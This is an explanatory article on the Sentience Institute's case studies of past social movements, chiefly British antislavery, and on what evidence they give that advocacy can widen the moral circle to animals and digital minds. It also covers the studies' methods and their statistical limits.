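# The Sentience Institute's studies of past social movements as evidence that the moral circle can be widened

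## What the institute set out to learn from history, and how

The Sentience Institute is a US non-profit think tank that studies how societies come to take account of beings they used to disregard. Jacy Reese Anthis and Kelly Anthis founded it in 2017, and Kelly Anthis was executive director for the first three years, according to the institute's profile of her. Its launch announcement described its goal as a society that fully considers the interests of every sentient being, whatever its sex, race, species, location or "substrate" (the material a mind runs on, such as brain tissue or silicon). The institute began with farmed animals and added artificial sentience as a second subject in late 2020, according to its own account a year later.

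The work builds on the idea of the moral circle, the set of beings whose interests a society's laws and norms take into account. According to Sentience Institute's *FAQ*, the image goes back to William Lecky's 1869 history of European morals, and the philosopher Peter Singer popularized it in 1981 with *The Expanding Circle*. Moral circle expansion means bringing more kinds of sentient beings into that set. The institute's standard example is Britain in the early 1800s, which brought enslaved people into its moral circle "to an extent". The qualification is needed because a law against trading in people does not give them equal standing.

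Digital minds are AI systems or other software, existing or merely possible, that can have experiences. The institute also calls this artificial sentience. In *2025 End of Year Summary*, Janet Pauketat (2026), a research fellow there, defines digital minds more loosely as systems that "appear to have" faculties such as reasoning, emotion and agency. A chatbot could meet that description without feeling anything. Digital minds are now the institute's main focus. In 2025 its staff ran another wave of a nationally representative survey on AI, morality and sentience, published papers from earlier waves, and interviewed heavy users of ChatGPT and the companion app Replika. They also continued a survey on animals and food technology that began in 2017. None of the projects Pauketat lists is a new historical case study.

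The Sentience Institute takes a longtermist view, which means that it judges present actions mainly by their effects on the very long-term future, when the number of sentient beings could be astronomically large. It therefore matters a great deal to the institute which beings people care about, and whether anyone can change that. The second question is about tractability, or how much progress extra effort can be expected to produce. The institute studies past movements because experiments can answer only part of this question. An experiment can isolate a single variable, but it rarely follows behaviour over the long run or captures how people in groups affect one another. Past movements provide decades of evidence on both. The institute also hopes that success for farmed animals would carry over to other sentient beings, so a lesson that helps farmed animals might help those beings too.

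### An argument in four steps

Advocates who want to extend moral concern to digital minds can build an argument on this research. It has four steps:

1. Past movements widened the moral circle.
2. Deliberate advocacy made a real difference to that change, which would not have come just the same through economics, war or luck.
3. The historical record shows which tactics help.
4. What held for earlier beneficiaries, such as enslaved people or prisoners, will hold for digital minds.

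Whether advocacy works at all is a separate question from which kind works best, though people easily confuse the two. A ranking of tactics could be correct even if every tactic on it achieves very little. A campaign can also change history without leaving much evidence of which part of it made the difference.

The institute's researchers designed the case studies mainly to compare tactics. Jamie Harris, who did most of this work, wrote a separate essay on the other question, which is how far a small group of thoughtful actors can steer history as they intend. The institute calls this historical tractability.

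### The five case studies

The institute had completed five case studies by the summer of 2021, as Harris (2021) noted in *Key Lessons From Social Movement History*. The founders, Anthis and Anthis (2017), wrote the first, *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, dated 1 December 2017. They asked what led the British government to ban the transatlantic slave trade in 1807 and then slavery in 1833, and what the movement against animal farming could learn from this history.

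The second study, *Social Movement Lessons From the US Anti-Abortion Movement* (Harris 2019), came out on 26 November 2019. Harris covered the years from 1966 onwards and counted the movement as an attempt to bring human fetuses into the moral circle. Harris expected the movement to be useful to study partly because it seemed to have failed. Most earlier studies of this kind had picked successful movements and then treated whatever those movements did as evidence of what works.

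*Social Movement Lessons from the US Anti-Death Penalty Movement* (Harris, 2020) followed on 22 May 2020. Here too, the expectation was that the movement had mostly failed. The movement sought to extend other people's right to life to convicted criminals. Harris also compared the United States with Europe, because the United States had kept a punishment that 105 other countries had abolished.

The fourth study, *Social Movement Lessons from the US Prisoners' Rights Movement*, covers the period from the 1950s onwards and appeared between May 2020 and April 2021. The last, *Social Movement Lessons from the Fair Trade Movement* (Harris 2021), is dated 1 April 2021. It treats the campaign for better terms for poor producers as an effort to widen the moral circle of people in rich countries to include distant human beings. None of the five movements campaigned for animals or machines.

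### How the researchers chose and wrote up their cases

The institute looked for movements that resemble the ones it wants to advise. Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, lists nine features that affect how well a case compares. Of these, who does the campaigning had the most influence on the choice of cases. In an ally-led movement, most of the campaigners are not the beings they campaign for. The farmed animal movement is ally-led because animals cannot campaign for themselves. The anti-abortion movement is also ally-led, but the US civil rights movement was not. For reasons like this, Harris left civil rights, gay rights and Indian independence off the priority list, although activists cite them often.

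Harris cites Extinction Rebellion, the environmentalist direct-action group, as an example of what can go wrong. Its co-founder Roger Hallam claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months. After three years of on-and-off protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. Harris suggests it may have fallen short because its leaders took their precedents from people fighting for their own rights, while environmentalism depends on allies.

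Other features concern the beneficiaries and the practice that harms them. Wildlife preservation is a closer match than feminism for work on animals or software, because wild animals are very unlike the voters asked to protect them, while women make up about half of any audience. Fair Trade is a better guide than the death penalty to changing a habit as ordinary as eating meat, because shoppers buy coffee every week and few people ever have anything to do with an execution.

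Harris also considers a movement's age, and gives British antislavery as the example of one that compares poorly because it happened so long ago. It compares better on leadership, since allies led most of the campaign.

Harris used no formula to combine the nine features and calls the choice of cases a subjective weighting. The availability of evidence also affected the choice. *How is SI Research Different from Existing Social Movement Literature* (Harris 2019) adds that the institute is generally more interested in cases "where deliberate action had greater effects". This preference makes sense for collecting tactics, but it biases the sample for anyone who wants to use the same cases to show that deliberate action usually has large effects. Including two movements that Harris expected to count as failures only partly corrects this bias.

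The researchers relied mostly on secondary sources, such as books and articles by historians and social scientists. They turned to original documents only to fill gaps, as when Kelly Anthis read parliamentary records for the antislavery report. This is much quicker than archival work, but it requires subjects with a large literature, whereas historians usually look for subjects that others have neglected. It also makes the reports depend on what historians chose to record, which makes Harris wary. Hal Rothman's history of American environmentalism, for instance, attributes the movement to post-war prosperity but, in Harris's view, offers no direct support for the claim. Harris concludes that the institute should gather the hard evidence from such books and discount their authors' opinions about causes.

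Each report separates a condensed chronology from a section on "strategic implications", so that readers can check the analysis against the facts or draw their own lessons for another country. In the later reports, Harris warns that events in neighbouring sentences of the chronology are not necessarily cause and effect. History takes up about 25,000 of the antislavery report's roughly 41,000 words, and the rest covers strategy and how the case compares to farmed animals.

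The researchers also do not morally assess the movements they study. Harris knew that most American animal advocates favour abortion rights and might be reluctant to learn from the anti-abortion movement, but argued that they were more likely to learn something new from a movement so different from their own.

Harris and the Anthises' most consequential choice was to identify factors that probably contributed to an outcome, generally without trying to measure how much each one contributed. Harris explains that measuring this would take too long and that nobody can rerun history with one factor removed. So a report can conclude that petitions, lobbying and slave revolts all helped end slavery, without ranking their importance. That may be enough for a campaigner looking for ideas, but showing that advocacy made a real difference also requires some idea of how much of the change came from advocates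 and how much from other causes.

The researchers did not write down formal hypotheses in advance. They had a list of open questions, such as whether campaigners should be confrontational and whether small reforms build momentum or breed complacency, and they noted whatever bore on them. Harris describes the reports as partly exploratory. Because the researchers considered so many questions while studying one movement at a time, some apparent lessons will be coincidences.

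This work differs from academic research mostly in its purpose. According to Harris, historians want to understand the past, and sociologists want to refine theories of how movements arise and succeed. Handbooks for activists, such as Saul Alinsky's *Rules for Radicals*, aim to give practical advice, but their historical examples are too thin to support strong claims about causes. The institute tries to give practical advice and show the evidence for it. Harris did not survey the academic literature systematically, and put the average confidence in these descriptions of academics' aims at 78% for historians and 70% for sociologists.

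### Why one case counts for little

In May 2019 Harris wrote a companion essay, *What Can the Farmed Animal Movement Learn from History?*, on how much anyone can learn this way, and became more sceptical about single cases while writing it. One problem is that causes are hard to establish. If the March on Washington of August 1963 caused the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to pass, peaceful mass demonstrations look like a good tactic. But there were also other protests, violent resistance and a wider political situation, and the sequence of events is not enough to separate their effects. Harris (2019) points out that professional historians often fail to settle such questions. After a century of work on the First World War, they still disagree about the relative importance of its causes, and they have no accepted ranking of the causes of the French Revolution either.

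This kind of disagreement is a little less damning than it looks. Several people at the institute suspect that academics get more credit for contesting an interpretation than for confirming it. If so, the best-studied events will attract the most rival explanations however good the evidence is, which would be a reason to distrust historians' conclusions more than the historical record itself.

Hindsight bias is a second reason for caution. People who know how an event turned out tend to believe, wrongly, that they would have predicted it. Harris cites a 1991 meta-analysis in which Jay Christensen-Szalanski and Cynthia Willham pooled 122 studies and found an average correlation of .17 between knowing an outcome and shifting one's estimate of its probability. Knowing the outcome therefore accounted for about 3% of the variation in people's estimates (.17 squared). By convention, a correlation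 of .1 is small and .3 is medium. Harris therefore treats hindsight bias as a reason to be only slightly less confident.

The average effect may understate hindsight bias in studies of successful movements, because these studies look back at events that happened, such as the abolition of slavery. On familiar tasks, after a correction for unreliable measurement, the effect was .24 for events that happened and .09 for events that did not. Warning people about the bias does not seem to remove it.

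The third problem is that one movement is only one data point, with many confounders, meaning other things that differed at the same time and could equally explain the result. This would be true even if every historian were unbiased. Lessons from single cases can also contradict each other. The First World War seems to show that escalating tension is a poor way to handle an aggressive power, while the Second seems to show that appeasement is just as bad.

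Harris's remedy is to look for patterns that recur across movements. Britain's ban on the slave trade seems to have made the later ban on slavery easier to win, but one case is weak evidence that partial reforms help the farmed animal movement. The evidence would be much stronger if the same sequence appeared in several movements that succeeded and was missing from those that failed. Harris decided to put significantly less weight on most individual cases and more on comparisons, and recommended that the institute divide its time accordingly. Jacy Reese Anthis, who edited the essay, did not noticeably change his mind about how much can be learned from history. Animal advocacy researchers surveyed by the institute in 2017 disagreed widely about the value of social movement evidence, giving it scores from 2 to 10.

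The model for such comparisons is a book by the sociologist William Gamson, who studied 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945. Among groups that set out to displace their opponents, 6% won new advantages for the people they represented, compared with 68% of the other groups. Most of the correlations Gamson found were much weaker. Another sociologist, Marco Giugni, compared three movements in three countries and found that the importance of public opinion and political allies varied by movement and country. Harris replies that Giugni tested broad conditions rather than particular tactics, which might have more consistent effects.

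Five cases are also very few for this purpose, so Harris added studies by other researchers when combining the results. Some came from Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends charities to donors. Its *Social Movement Analysis* project is now closed, and the organisation says the project no longer represents the quality of its current research.

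## The British antislavery report

British antislavery is the institute's clearest case of success. In 1787, Britons who wanted to end the slave trade looked eccentric or naive to most people who had heard of them. Parliament banned slavery itself 46 years later. Anthis and Anthis use "abolition" for the 1807 ban on the transatlantic slave trade and "emancipation" for the 1833 ban on slavery. The distinction matters because slavery continued after the first ban, which campaigners had expected to end it.

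### From Somerset's case to emancipation

Charles Stewart had brought James Somerset, an enslaved man, to England, and in 1772 he tried to ship him to Jamaica. Granville Sharp, a clerk who had taught himself the law on slavery, got the case before Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice. Mansfield freed Somerset, reasoning that slavery was so "odious" that only an explicit law could support it. Newspapers followed the case closely, but it did not lead to an antislavery movement. Mansfield later insisted that he had decided only that owners could not remove enslaved people from England by force.

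Quakers sent Parliament its first petition against the slave trade in 1783. Peers praised their compassion but did nothing. A committee of six Quakers lobbied influential people for three more years, with little success. In 1787 they joined Sharp and another Anglican, Thomas Clarkson, to found the Abolition Committee. Clarkson had come to the subject through a Cambridge essay contest that he had simply wanted to win. William Wilberforce, a conservative MP, agreed to lead the cause in Parliament. Sharp wanted to demand immediate emancipation, but the others chose to attack only the trade, because colonial self-government and property law protected slavery itself. They reasoned that if planters could no longer buy replacements, they would have to treat enslaved people better or slavery would dwindle.

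Public interest rose sharply within months. The *Gentleman's Magazine* did not mention slavery in 1787 but mentioned it 68 times in 1788. In Manchester, which sold cloth to slave ships, about one in five people signed a petition against the slave trade. MPs passed the first regulation of the trade that year, by 56 votes to 5 according to Anthis and Anthis, who took their vote counts mostly from parliamentary records. The act limited how many people a ship could carry and required a doctor on board.

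The Commons rejected abolition in 1791 by 163 to 88. Women, who had no vote, responded by boycotting West Indian sugar. About 4–6% of the population took part, and sales fell by a third to a half. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions with 390,000 signatures, more than there were eligible voters. MPs still voted down immediate abolition, 158 to 109, but agreed by 151 to 132 to end the trade from 1796. The House of Lords then held slow hearings until the session ended and the bill died.

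By then enslaved people had risen in St. Domingue, the French colony, now Haiti, that grew a third of the world's sugar. Britain went to war with revolutionary France in 1793, and the government began to treat reformers as potential traitors. A 1795 law restricted public meetings to fifty people, and the local abolition committees stopped meeting. Wilberforce kept introducing bills. The 1796 bill failed by 74 votes to 70, apparently because a handful of supporters were at the opera, with tickets allegedly bought by slavery's defenders.

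The rebels in St. Domingue declared independence in 1804. That year the Commons passed immediate abolition of the slave trade for the first time, 124 to 49, and the Lords postponed it again. After a wartime act restricted part of it in 1806, abolition of the trade passed in 1807, by 100 to 36 in the Lords and without a formal count in the Commons.

Slavery continued after the slave trade ended, and the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell only from 775,000 to 665,000 between 1807 and 1833. Campaigners founded a new society in 1823, and MPs approved milder reforms, including a day of rest on Sundays and limits on whipping, but left enforcement to the colonial legislatures, which mostly ignored them. Elizabeth Heyrick, a former teacher, published a pamphlet demanding immediate emancipation, and women's societies took up the demand before the men's did. At the end of 1831, enslaved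 people in Jamaica rebelled and burned more than two hundred plantations. The Reform Act of 1832 then widened the electorate, and people expected it to halve the number of MPs with West Indian interests. Around 200 candidates pledged to support emancipation.

Emancipation passed in 1833 by 206 to 89 in the Commons and 31 to 16 in the Lords. The government paid slaveholders compensation worth roughly 40% of the national budget. The people they had enslaved got nothing and had to keep working for them unpaid as "apprentices" until 1838.

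Abolition made it illegal to own people, but how far it widened the moral circle is debatable. Hardly any campaigners thought that freed people should be the equals of white Britons, and Wilberforce once chaired a dinner at which African and Asian guests ate behind a screen.

### What the report tells campaigners to do

Anthis and Anthis first advise opponents of animal farming to put political campaigns ahead of attempts to change what individuals buy. The sugar boycott hurt sales briefly, but the revolt in St. Domingue cut the supply of sugar, prices rose, and planters in other colonies recovered much of what the boycott had cost them. The boycott took little effort away from politics, because most boycotters were women, who had few other ways to take part. Anthis and Anthis think modern veganism has more in common with the American "free produce" movement of the 1820s, whose members avoided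 everything that enslaved people had made. The movement had no apparent economic effect, and leaders such as William Lloyd Garrison abandoned it within two decades. This lesson has better support than most in the report because it rests on a comparison, although the two campaigns took place in different countries and decades.

A second recommendation is to campaign first for a measure that the public will accept but that will still seriously damage the industry. The model is the Abolition Committee's decision in 1787 to target the slave trade. For animals, the candidates include a ban on new slaughterhouses or on the largest farms. But the committee chose the trade largely because of two legal obstacles that hardly apply to animal farming, and Anthis and Anthis concede that advocates today may be able to aim higher.

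Smaller reforms are a harder question, because they might satisfy the public and so prolong the institution. The Abolition Committee itself worried about this in 1788. Anthis and Anthis conclude that reforms probably build momentum, at least if:

- advocates present them as steps towards ending the institution;
- advocates do not exaggerate how much they help the victims; and
- the industry fails to carry them out fully.

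The third condition, that the reform fails, comes from the 1820s. In 1833 the Colonial Secretary told MPs that the colonies had left the reforms "unheeded and disregarded", and this defiance seems to have turned moderates towards emancipation. Campaigners would find this condition awkward to rely on, because they control what they say about a reform but the industry determines whether it fails. A reform that worked might have made slavery more durable. Anthis and Anthis list whether to help enforce reforms among the questions that the history leaves unclear.

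Anthis and Anthis also advise campaigners to make a few freed individuals famous. Olaudah Equiano, who had bought his own freedom, published a bestselling autobiography in 1789, and tens of thousands of Britons heard him speak. The Abolition Committee deserves little credit for this, because although its members knew Equiano, Anthis and Anthis found no record that they planned strategy with him or any other formerly enslaved person.

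Some of the lessons depend heavily on who draws them. Benjamin Lay, an 18th-century Quaker, once stabbed a hollowed-out Bible full of red juice during a religious meeting, splattering some other Quakers with "blood" to symbolize their community's complicity in slavery. The Quakers disowned him. Anthis and Anthis take this as evidence against dramatic protest before the public supports the cause. According to the historian Wyman-McCarthy's *Antislavery in What We Owe the Future* (2023), the philosopher William MacAskill keeps a picture of Lay on his desk and admires his willingness to promote unpopular ideas in the face of ridicule. Quaker leaders condemned slaveholding in 1754, but it is unknown whether Lay hastened or delayed this.

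### How close the parallel with animal farming is

Anthis and Anthis compare slavery with animal farming because both treat sentient beings as property. They warn against crude comparisons, such as setting pictures of chained people beside pictures of chained animals. Most people regard animals as inferior, so such comparisons tend to degrade Black people, whom slavery's defenders routinely likened to cattle and apes. These comparisons can reinforce racism, especially when a white person makes them, and may also strengthen prejudice against animals.

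The most important similarities in the report are between the campaigns against slavery and animal farming. The victims' allies led both campaigns in politics. Most British consumers never saw a plantation, just as most shoppers today never see a slaughterhouse. Both industries argued mainly that they were economically necessary, outspent their critics, and claimed in their advertising that they treated their victims kindly.

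Several differences make animal farming the harder target:

- Some Black people in Britain were legally free, could own property and could testify in court, which helped the public imagine others doing so. No animal has that standing.
- Free workers could produce the same sugar. Without good substitutes, a ban on animal farming would take the product away.
- Most people now eat animals several times a day, while a Briton's link to slavery was more distant.
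- Enslaved people could make slavery dangerous and expensive by rebelling. Animals cannot do this on any comparable scale.
- Working-class Britons already resented the upper classes who profited from slavery, and some knew forced labour themselves from the navy's press gangs.

Other differences favour the animal movement. Profits from slavery and the slave trade may have made up 5% of British national income, whereas all US agriculture, including crops, made up 0.7% of GDP when Anthis and Anthis wrote. Campaigners now also have video, and women can vote. The report does not weight the items on these lists, so they cannot settle whether the parallel is close enough. But the items about rebellion and substitutes deserve the most attention, because they bear on why Parliament acted.

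### The wartime act of 1806

The Foreign Slave Trade Act is the best test of how much the advocates achieved, because they planned it and the plan worked. James Stephen, a lawyer who advised Wilberforce, suggested that Wilberforce set aside his usual bill and instead seek to ban Britons from trading slaves with France and its allies. More than half of the British trade may have been going to foreign colonies. The Attorney General introduced the bill as a war measure. Abolitionist MPs barely mentioned the evils of slavery, and Wilberforce did not speak at all. Banastre Tarleton, a leading defender of the trade, realized what the abolitionists were doing but could not rouse enough of the few MPs present, and the bill passed 35 to 13.

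Supporters did less to hide the bill's abolitionist purpose in the Lords. Three peers openly backed it as a step towards full abolition, and the Prime Minister, Lord Grenville, more or less admitted that it was one. When opponents produced a petition from Manchester, abolitionists hurriedly collected five times as many signatures there. The bill passed 43 to 18.

None of this would have been possible without the war. It gave patriotic MPs a reason to vote for the bill, and Prime Minister William Pitt had set a recent precedent with an 1805 order against selling slaves to captured colonies. Pitt died early in 1806 and was succeeded by Grenville, who cared more about abolition and had more influence in the Lords. But an earlier war with France, in the 1790s, had greatly harmed the movement because the government restricted public meetings.

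Crediting the advocates with the result requires knowing how much of the trade the act stopped and whether ministers would have passed something similar for purely military reasons. Anthis and Anthis cite the historians Seymour Drescher, who puts the cut at a quarter, and Robert Fogel, who puts it at three-quarters. Anthis and Anthis add that the trade varied so much from year to year that the fall might mean little. Pitt's order suggests that ministers might have acted for military reasons alone, but he issued it after Wilberforce had pleaded for it.

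It is hardest to establish whether abolition in 1807 depended on the act. The Commons had already voted for abolition in 1804, but the Lords stood in the way. Grenville's arrival may have been enough to change that, helped by the election of 1806, in which the slave trade was a major issue for the first time. But the act showed that the Lords could be won over, and it revived a tired movement. Stephen clearly saw an opening and used it skilfully. The episode is therefore a good lesson in tactics, but weaker evidence that advocates can bring about change when no such opening exists.

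### Did advocacy end British slavery?

Anthis and Anthis did not set out to answer this question, which historians have debated for eighty years. Eric Williams, a historian and later Prime Minister of Trinidad and Tobago, argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that Britain gave up slavery because its West Indian colonies were becoming less profitable and free-market ideas were spreading. If Williams was right, campaigners were pressing for a change that was already under way. Wyman-McCarthy explains that research in the 1970s disproved the claim about profits, though the claim about ideas lasted longer. Drescher, a prominent figure in that research, argued that slavery mattered more to the British economy in the decades around 1800 than at any other time.

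Economics may still help explain the timing of abolition. An MP estimated in 1807 that the net income of the West Indian colonies had fallen by half or more over the previous decade. Planters had expanded too fast after the collapse of St. Domingue, and Napoleon was trying to keep British goods out of Europe. A slump like this can weaken an industry's lobby at a crucial moment even if the industry's long-term prospects are good.

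But Britain paid heavily to end slavery, which is hard to explain if slavery ended simply because it had stopped being useful. Besides the compensation, the campaign to suppress other countries' slave trading cost about £12.5 million. According to Fogel, British consumers paid 48% more for sugar in the first four years of freedom than in the last four of slavery. Fogel argues that aristocrats gave way on slavery in the 1833 vote to placate a public that was also making demands on issues the aristocrats cared about more. Even on that account, somebody had to create the public demand, and the petitioners and lecturers helped do so.

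Enslaved people themselves have a strong claim to the credit. Anthis and Anthis are not quite consistent about this. When comparing the movements, they doubt that the failed rebellions did much for either law. Yet they report that officials and a vice admiral warned in the early 1830s of revolts that Britain could not contain, and they accept that Parliament might never have set a firm deadline without that fear. In its own study of the movement, Animal Charity Evaluators thought the failed Demerara uprising of the 1820s made British opinion more favourable to emancipation. If revolt was decisive, the history is less encouraging for movements whose beneficiaries cannot revolt.

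MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good), drew on this history in *What We Owe the Future* (2022) to argue that the end of slavery was not inevitable. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* (2022) objects that MacAskill credits abolition to moral change and neglects revolution, war and the buying-off of slaveholders. This is a little unfair, since MacAskill names enslaved rebels among those who ended slavery. But the complaint about emphasis seems right, because a movement that had to compensate its opponents on such a scale did not win by persuasion alone.

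Much of MacAskill's case rests on the work of the historian Christopher Leslie Brown, whose book *Moral Capital* (2006) is about why the movement arose when it did. Many Britons already felt that slavery was wrong but did nothing about it. In *Making Sense of Moral Change*, an interview with the magazine *Asterisk*, Brown says that such a gap between values and action is normal. The American Revolution led Britons and Americans to blame each other for slavery, which turned private discomfort into a political issue. The movement then arose while the slave trade was flourishing, which is further evidence against Williams.

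Brown thinks slavery could have lasted well into the 20th century, and that no country abolished it independently of British example or force. The second claim looks too strong. Haiti's rebels freed themselves before Britain banned the slave trade, and Chile and Mexico emancipated their slaves in the 1820s, before Britain did. Brown is also more careful than some of the people who cite the book. Brown's book calls the origins of the British movement "deeply contingent", but in the interview Brown says only that the eventual worldwide rejection of slavery was not inevitable, and declines to call it unlikely or highly contingent. *Reclaiming Moral Capital* quotes MacAskill as saying that the outcome was "at least arguably" significantly contingent.

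Advocates tend to welcome the idea that slavery was not bound to end, because it means the campaigners may have changed the course of history. Otherwise they could only have hastened abolition, although even a few years would have mattered a great deal to hundreds of thousands of people. But if a few people could change the outcome, so could luck. Wyman-McCarthy points out that Brown stresses the unusual moment, while MacAskill stresses the choices that activists made. A later movement can copy only the choices. The Abolition Committee did not bring about Britain's loss of America, the revolt in St. Domingue or Pitt's death. An equally able and determined group might have got nowhere twenty years earlier, and few people today would have heard of it.

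The years from 1783 to 1788 offer some evidence that the campaigners' choices mattered too. Britain had already lost America when the Quakers petitioned in 1783, and Parliament ignored them. By 1788 Parliament was receiving many petitions. In between, the Quakers had recruited Anglicans to speak for the cause, and Clarkson had travelled the country gathering evidence and support. The change came too quickly for a slow economic shift to explain it easily. But Clarkson then spent half a year in Paris trying to help French abolitionists build a movement, and he failed because France was in the middle of a revolution.

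## What recurs across movements: success rates and tactics

British antislavery may have been a rare exception. To judge whether it was, we need to know roughly how often campaigns achieve their goals, including campaigns that few people remember. *How Tractable is Changing the Course of History?* (Harris, 2019) collects the figures that social scientists had produced by then.

### How often campaigns succeed

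The oldest figures come from Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups. Gamson asked whether each group's opponents came to accept it, for instance by negotiating with it or formally recognizing it, and whether the people it spoke for gained new advantages. Harris gives the results:

- 20 groups won both acceptance and new advantages.
- 6 won new advantages only.
- 5 won acceptance only.
- 22 won neither.

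Of the 53 groups Gamson studied, 26 (49%) won new advantages. Abigail Fuller, summarizing research on nonviolent action, notes that Gamson chose the groups at random from hundreds, so he did not hand-pick the winners. But he could only choose from groups that had left enough records to study, and many groups fold before that. Harris raises this problem but does not quantify it. If, for illustration, there were nine unrecorded failures for every group Gamson studied, only 26 of 530 groups would have succeeded, or about 5%. Nobody knows the real number of unrecorded failures. A donor choosing among established organisations can reasonably use the 49% figure, but someone thinking of founding a new one should expect worse odds.

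Gamson's counts also don't show whether a movement caused the gains its constituents received. *The Political Consequences of Social Movements* (Amenta, Caren and colleagues, 2010) describes cases where such a count could understate or overstate a movement's influence. The Townsend Plan, an American pensioners' movement of the 1930s, demanded $200 a month for the elderly and never got it, but the legislators it endorsed raised spending on old-age programmes. Conversely, Asian Americans, Latinos and American Indians gained from federal affirmative action rules that the organisations representing them had done little to obtain. White ethnic groups lobbied for the same benefits and failed.

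Later researchers pooled published studies instead of counting groups. Paul Burstein and April Linton reviewed 53 articles and found that 31% of interest groups and movement organisations had a substantial effect on policy. Another 13% had a statistically significant effect of unstated importance. For political parties the figures were 15% and 32%, so parties did about as well overall.

Katrin Uba partly repeated this exercise in *The Contextual Dependence of Movement Outcomes* (2009), using 74 articles published between 1990 and 2007. According to Harris, 51.6% of the 244 organisations in these articles directly affected policy, and another 20.9% had an effect that depended on something else, such as public opinion.

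Amenta and colleagues reviewed 45 articles on 54 movements. In 50 of the 54 cases, the original researchers had found at least one positive effect. That is a low bar, because one positive result for any measure of the movement, such as its membership or number of protests, was enough. Amenta and colleagues classed 38 of the effects as strong or moderate. In 47 of the 50 positive cases, the effect depended on outside conditions, such as a favourable balance of political power.

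The articles also over-represent famous movements. Labour, Black civil rights and feminism make up 24 of the 54 cases, and only 3 of those 24 showed weak effects or none. Of the other 30, 13 showed weak, absent or negative effects. Many of the same articles appear in Uba's review, so the two reviews are not independent evidence.

Newer reviews are less encouraging. In *Testing Theories about Advocacy and Public Policy* (2020), Burstein examined every test of such theories published in 25 major journals between 2000 and 2018. The theories generally predict that advocacy will affect policy, and their predictions matched the data just over half the time. Burstein's *Why Do Lobbying, Protest, and Other Forms of Advocacy Often Fail* (2020) adds that researchers who expect advocacy to change policy are disappointed more often than not. *The Impact of Public Opinion and Advocacy on Public Policy*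 (2024) covers articles from 68 journals that estimated the effects of both public opinion and advocacy. Most often, neither had any influence.

Burstein thinks that estimates of advocacy's impact probably depend on whether researchers also account for public opinion, but Uba found that accounting for it generally made no difference.

The reviews differ on whether a typical organisation changes policy at all, but none suggests that movements usually win by their own efforts. Marco Giugni and Sakura Yamasaki reanalysed environmental, anti-nuclear and peace movements in the United States, Italy and Switzerland, and found no country or policy area in which mobilization alone had brought about change. Felix Kolb, whose work Harris considers among the most rigorous on this question, concluded that movements without political openings fail however strong they are. The British abolitionists, who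 needed a war and a sympathetic Prime Minister, fit this pattern. But Kolb also thinks movements can create some of their own openings. For example, civil rights protests pushed the issue to the top of the American agenda, and anti-nuclear protests in Austria, Germany and Sweden weakened voters' ties to the ruling parties.

Some of the cleanest evidence that campaigning causes political change comes from studies of rain on the day of a rally. Rain keeps people at home regardless of local politics, so researchers can compare rainy and dry districts almost as if they had run an experiment. Harris cites one such study on the Tea Party, a conservative American movement, in which an extra 0.1% of the population at protests corresponded to a rise of 1.9 percentage points in the Republican share of the vote. A similar study found that violent protests reduced the vote for Democratic candidates,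 so protest can also backfire. According to TriplePundit's *Do Protest Movements Work?* (2022), a broader review by James Ozden and Sam Glover of Social Change Lab, a research group, found that protest movements can change public debate and opinion but that their rate of success varies.

### Whether small groups can steer history

Harris concluded that small groups of thoughtful actors can significantly influence the course of history, including towards a wider moral circle. The first of two main reservations is contingency, by which Harris means luck and decisions that outsiders can hardly influence, such as those a politician makes with a single adviser. The second is that slow, indirect causes such as economic growth leave less for deliberate campaigning to achieve.

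Besides the success rates, Harris discussed four historical cases as evidence: the industrial revolution, the First World War, the French Revolution and American environmentalism in the 1960s. None of these comes from the institute's five movement reports. Four of the reports did not exist yet, and Harris mostly wanted events whose causes historians had already analysed thoroughly. The institute's argument that change is achievable therefore does not rest on those reports.

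Three of the four cases give the conclusion little support. Harris thought long-term forces had made something like the industrial revolution hard to prevent. The First World War looks more like an accident. Five of the six assassins waiting for Archduke Franz Ferdinand in Sarajevo failed, and the sixth got his chance only because the Archduke's driver took a wrong turn. This shows that small events can have enormous consequences, but it hardly shows that anyone can choose what those consequences will be. In France, ministers such as Turgot and Necker tried to reform the state's finances gradually, but the court and nobility blocked them.

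Environmentalism is more encouraging. Historians are unusually united in thinking that Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* mattered a great deal. Animal Charity Evaluators estimated that Carson plausibly brought forward pesticide regulation and the modern American movement by one to ten years, though Harris thinks ten is unlikely. But she may mostly have hastened a change that was already coming, since Americans were growing richer, spending more time outdoors and hearing more about pollution.

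Harris and Jacy Reese Anthis, who edited the essay, recorded how the work changed their minds. Both began by thinking that key actors have low or medium influence over history. Harris came to think that contingency matters more, which makes history harder to steer. Anthis became slightly more optimistic, partly because historians agreed less than he expected that events such as the First World War were inevitable. The success rates in the reviews were also a little higher than he expected, though Burstein's later reviews weaken this reason for optimism.

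### The 2021 comparison of movements

Harris returned to tactics in June 2021, when all five reports were finished. Harris added case studies by other researchers, on subjects such as children's rights, environmentalism and American antislavery, and scored the European and American campaigns against the death penalty separately. Harris scored each movement on 43 metrics. Some measured success in changing institutions, individual behaviour and public opinion. Others recorded Harris's rough impression of how the movement had divided its resources among tactics, or its position on choices such as whether to be confrontational.

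Harris then looked for relationships between metrics using Spearman's rank correlation, which ranks the movements on each of two metrics and measures how closely the two orders match. The result runs from 1, when the orders are identical, to −1, when one is the reverse of the other. Harris called a correlation significant if one at least that strong would occur less than 5% of the time between unrelated metrics. Harris also compared the case studies to find lessons that recurred in several movements.

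The 5% test gives little protection against chance correlations when there are so many metrics. The 43 metrics form 903 possible pairs (43 × 42 ÷ 2). If Harris had tested every pair, and no two metrics were really related, about 45 pairs would still have passed. Harris did not test them all, so the number of false positives is probably lower. But Harris reported only significant correlations, and left out some of those as especially misleading because of known confounders or problems with the method.

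The non-significant results were left out because a test on so few movements will miss many real relationships, so a non-significant result is only weak evidence that no relationship exists. But readers who see only the significant correlations cannot judge how many of them are due to chance. Those due to chance will also look strong, because with ten movements, for example, a rank correlation has to be about 0.65 or stronger to be significant. The scores could also be biased, because the same person judged both what each movement did and how well it succeeded.

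Harris used the statistics mainly to clarify ideas and warns that some recommendations have relatively weak support. The histories behind each recommendation therefore matter more than the correlations.

### Advice to farmed animal advocates

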